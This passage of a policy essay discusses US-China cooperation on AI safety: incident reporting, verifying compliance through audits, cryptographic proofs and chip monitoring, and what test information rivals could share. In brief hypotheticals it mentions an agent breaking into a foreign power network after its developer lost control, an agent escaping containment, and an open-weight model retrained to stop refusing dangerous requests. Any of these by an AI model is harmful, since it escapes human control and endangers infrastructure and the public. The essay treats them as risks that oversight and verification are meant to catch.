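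An incident channel would still be worth having. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials would have to decide whether the US military was attacking them. A quick message that a company had lost control of the agent and shut it down could prevent a dangerous response. Chinese officials would have to consider that the message might be a lie to cover a real attack, so the message should include details they can check, such as the addresses the agent used and the time it stopped.

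Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, says the two countries should begin by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. They also need developers to find accidents quickly. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, mostly because it did not know the breach had happened, and a hotline between governments would not have shortened that part of the delay.

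The two countries are also building separate groups of partners. The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* reports that China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 members and soon had 37, mostly from the Global South. On the American side, 26 countries have joined Pax Silica, the supply chain initiative behind the San Francisco Declaration. The groups overlap a little. Kazakhstan belongs to both and also signed the Call, while Australia agreed to an AI safety dialogue with China days after signing the Declaration. Such countries could share testing methods between the two groups if direct talks stalled.

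Some Chinese experts see little reason to slow their industry. Gao Wen, who directs a large laboratory in Shenzhen, told the Hong Kong forum that "development is paramount" and that restrictions should target systems that could rewrite their own goals or exceed their design limits. He and the other speakers still thought the two countries could cooperate on safety. Pre-release testing fits that view better than a general slowdown, because developers could still release models that test well.

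### How rivals could check each other's claims

Governments can cooperate without fully trusting each other. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, because restraint makes sense only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

How confident a government must be that its rival will comply depends on the stakes. In a hypothetical case, a month of compulsory testing saves a country $10 billion in expected harm if its rival does the same, and costs it $4 billion in lost business if the rival cheats. The country can expect to gain from testing if it thinks the chance of the rival complying is above about 29%. This calculation leaves out the temptation to cheat while the other side complies. To counter that temptation, verification also has to make cheating likely to be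 caught.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, distinguishes three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Its Chinese and Western authors want governments to turn broad goals into specific claims that someone can check. "Our models are safe" is too vague to check, but each approach could test a narrower claim.

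A government might claim that every frontier model its companies released in the past year had a hacking test before outsiders could use it. Inspectors or auditors could check this claim by picking some of the releases, comparing test dates with launch dates, and interviewing staff. If the companies had skipped the test for two of 20 releases, checking five at random would catch at least one of the two about 45% of the time, and checking ten would catch at least one about 76% of the time.

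People can also notice things that are missing from the records. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection as a verification mechanism, since employees can confirm or contradict a company's claims. It also warns that developers' reports don't replace outside checks. The United States and China would have difficulty getting inspectors into each other's companies at all. Each side might start by letting a neutral country's auditors visit one company.

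A developer might claim that the model it now sells is the one that blocked 97% of dangerous requests in an agreed test. It could support this claim with the same kind of cryptographic proof that foreign testers might use to confirm which model they were testing. Lawfare suggests that the United States and China could use such techniques to verify each other's compliance with an AI treaty without revealing their secrets.

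Such proofs are slow, and they cover only the model that the developer chose to include. A company could prove everything about a safe model while keeping a more dangerous one elsewhere.

To find an undeclared model, a rival would have to watch the data centres. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, by amodo, gives an example of a claim the rival could check there, that a group of chips is only running finished models and not training new ones. Large training runs usually need many chips to exchange huge amounts of data, so meters on the cables between them could help to confirm the claim. Distinguishing training from ordinary use is harder than it used to be, because developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt tasks and learn from the results, and those attempts look a lot like ordinary use.

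Infrastructure checks work best for very large projects. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 100,000 chips need about 29 days to perform the 10^26 operations that American states use as their threshold. A hidden group of 1,000 chips would need almost eight years. But 1,000 chips are more than enough to retrain an existing open-weight model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, and inspectors would probably miss that.

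China might suspect that a monitoring device in an American chip was there to spy. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s, the most advanced chips it can buy from Nvidia under licence, while it tries to develop its own. A monitoring system built only into American chips would therefore cover less and less of Chinese AI. The two countries would have to design the monitoring equipment together, or take apart and inspect each other's.

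Each approach covers some of what the others miss. Infrastructure checks can reveal an undeclared training run, proofs can link a test result to the model on sale, and people can find out whether anyone ignored the result. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative technical advances. However, the equipment may not be ready, and either government might not allow it into its data centres.

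### What they could share safely

The United States and China could start by sharing information that is useful for safety and reveals little else. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes verification methods and shared protocols as suitable areas for cooperation. Sharing test methods requires more care, because a good test of a dangerous ability can contain instructions for using it.

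| Subject | Could share | Should keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Time, affected systems, whether the agent is still running, whom to call | Working attack code |
| Hacking tests | Number of runs, time limits, scoring rules | Flaws that nobody has fixed |
| Biology tests | How experts wrote and checked the questions | The questions and answers |
| Safeguards | The share of dangerous requests that got through | The wording that worked |
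| Containment | The type of mistake that let an agent out | Passwords and network plans |

Rivals could also use open-weight models to compare their tests, as friendly institutes might. CAISI has already tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, and a Chinese institute could run its own hacking tests on the same weights and publish the scores. If the scores differed, the two sides could discuss the number of attempts, time limits and scoring before they discussed any actual attack.

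Each side could keep its questions secret but publish a digital fingerprint of every question before a test. It could later reveal some harmless questions, and the other side could check them against the fingerprints. A match would show that the tester had not replaced those questions afterwards, but the other side still could not judge the quality of the questions that stayed secret.

Elicitation methods are the hardest to share. If American testers explained how they had raised a model's hacking score from 30% to 55%, Chinese testers could find dangers they had been missing, but Chinese hackers could use the same advice to get more out of their own models. The same would be true if Chinese testers shared their methods. The two governments could instead tell each other how much the score rose and how much computing time the test used. Each would then learn that its own tests might be too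 weak, but not how to carry out a better attack.
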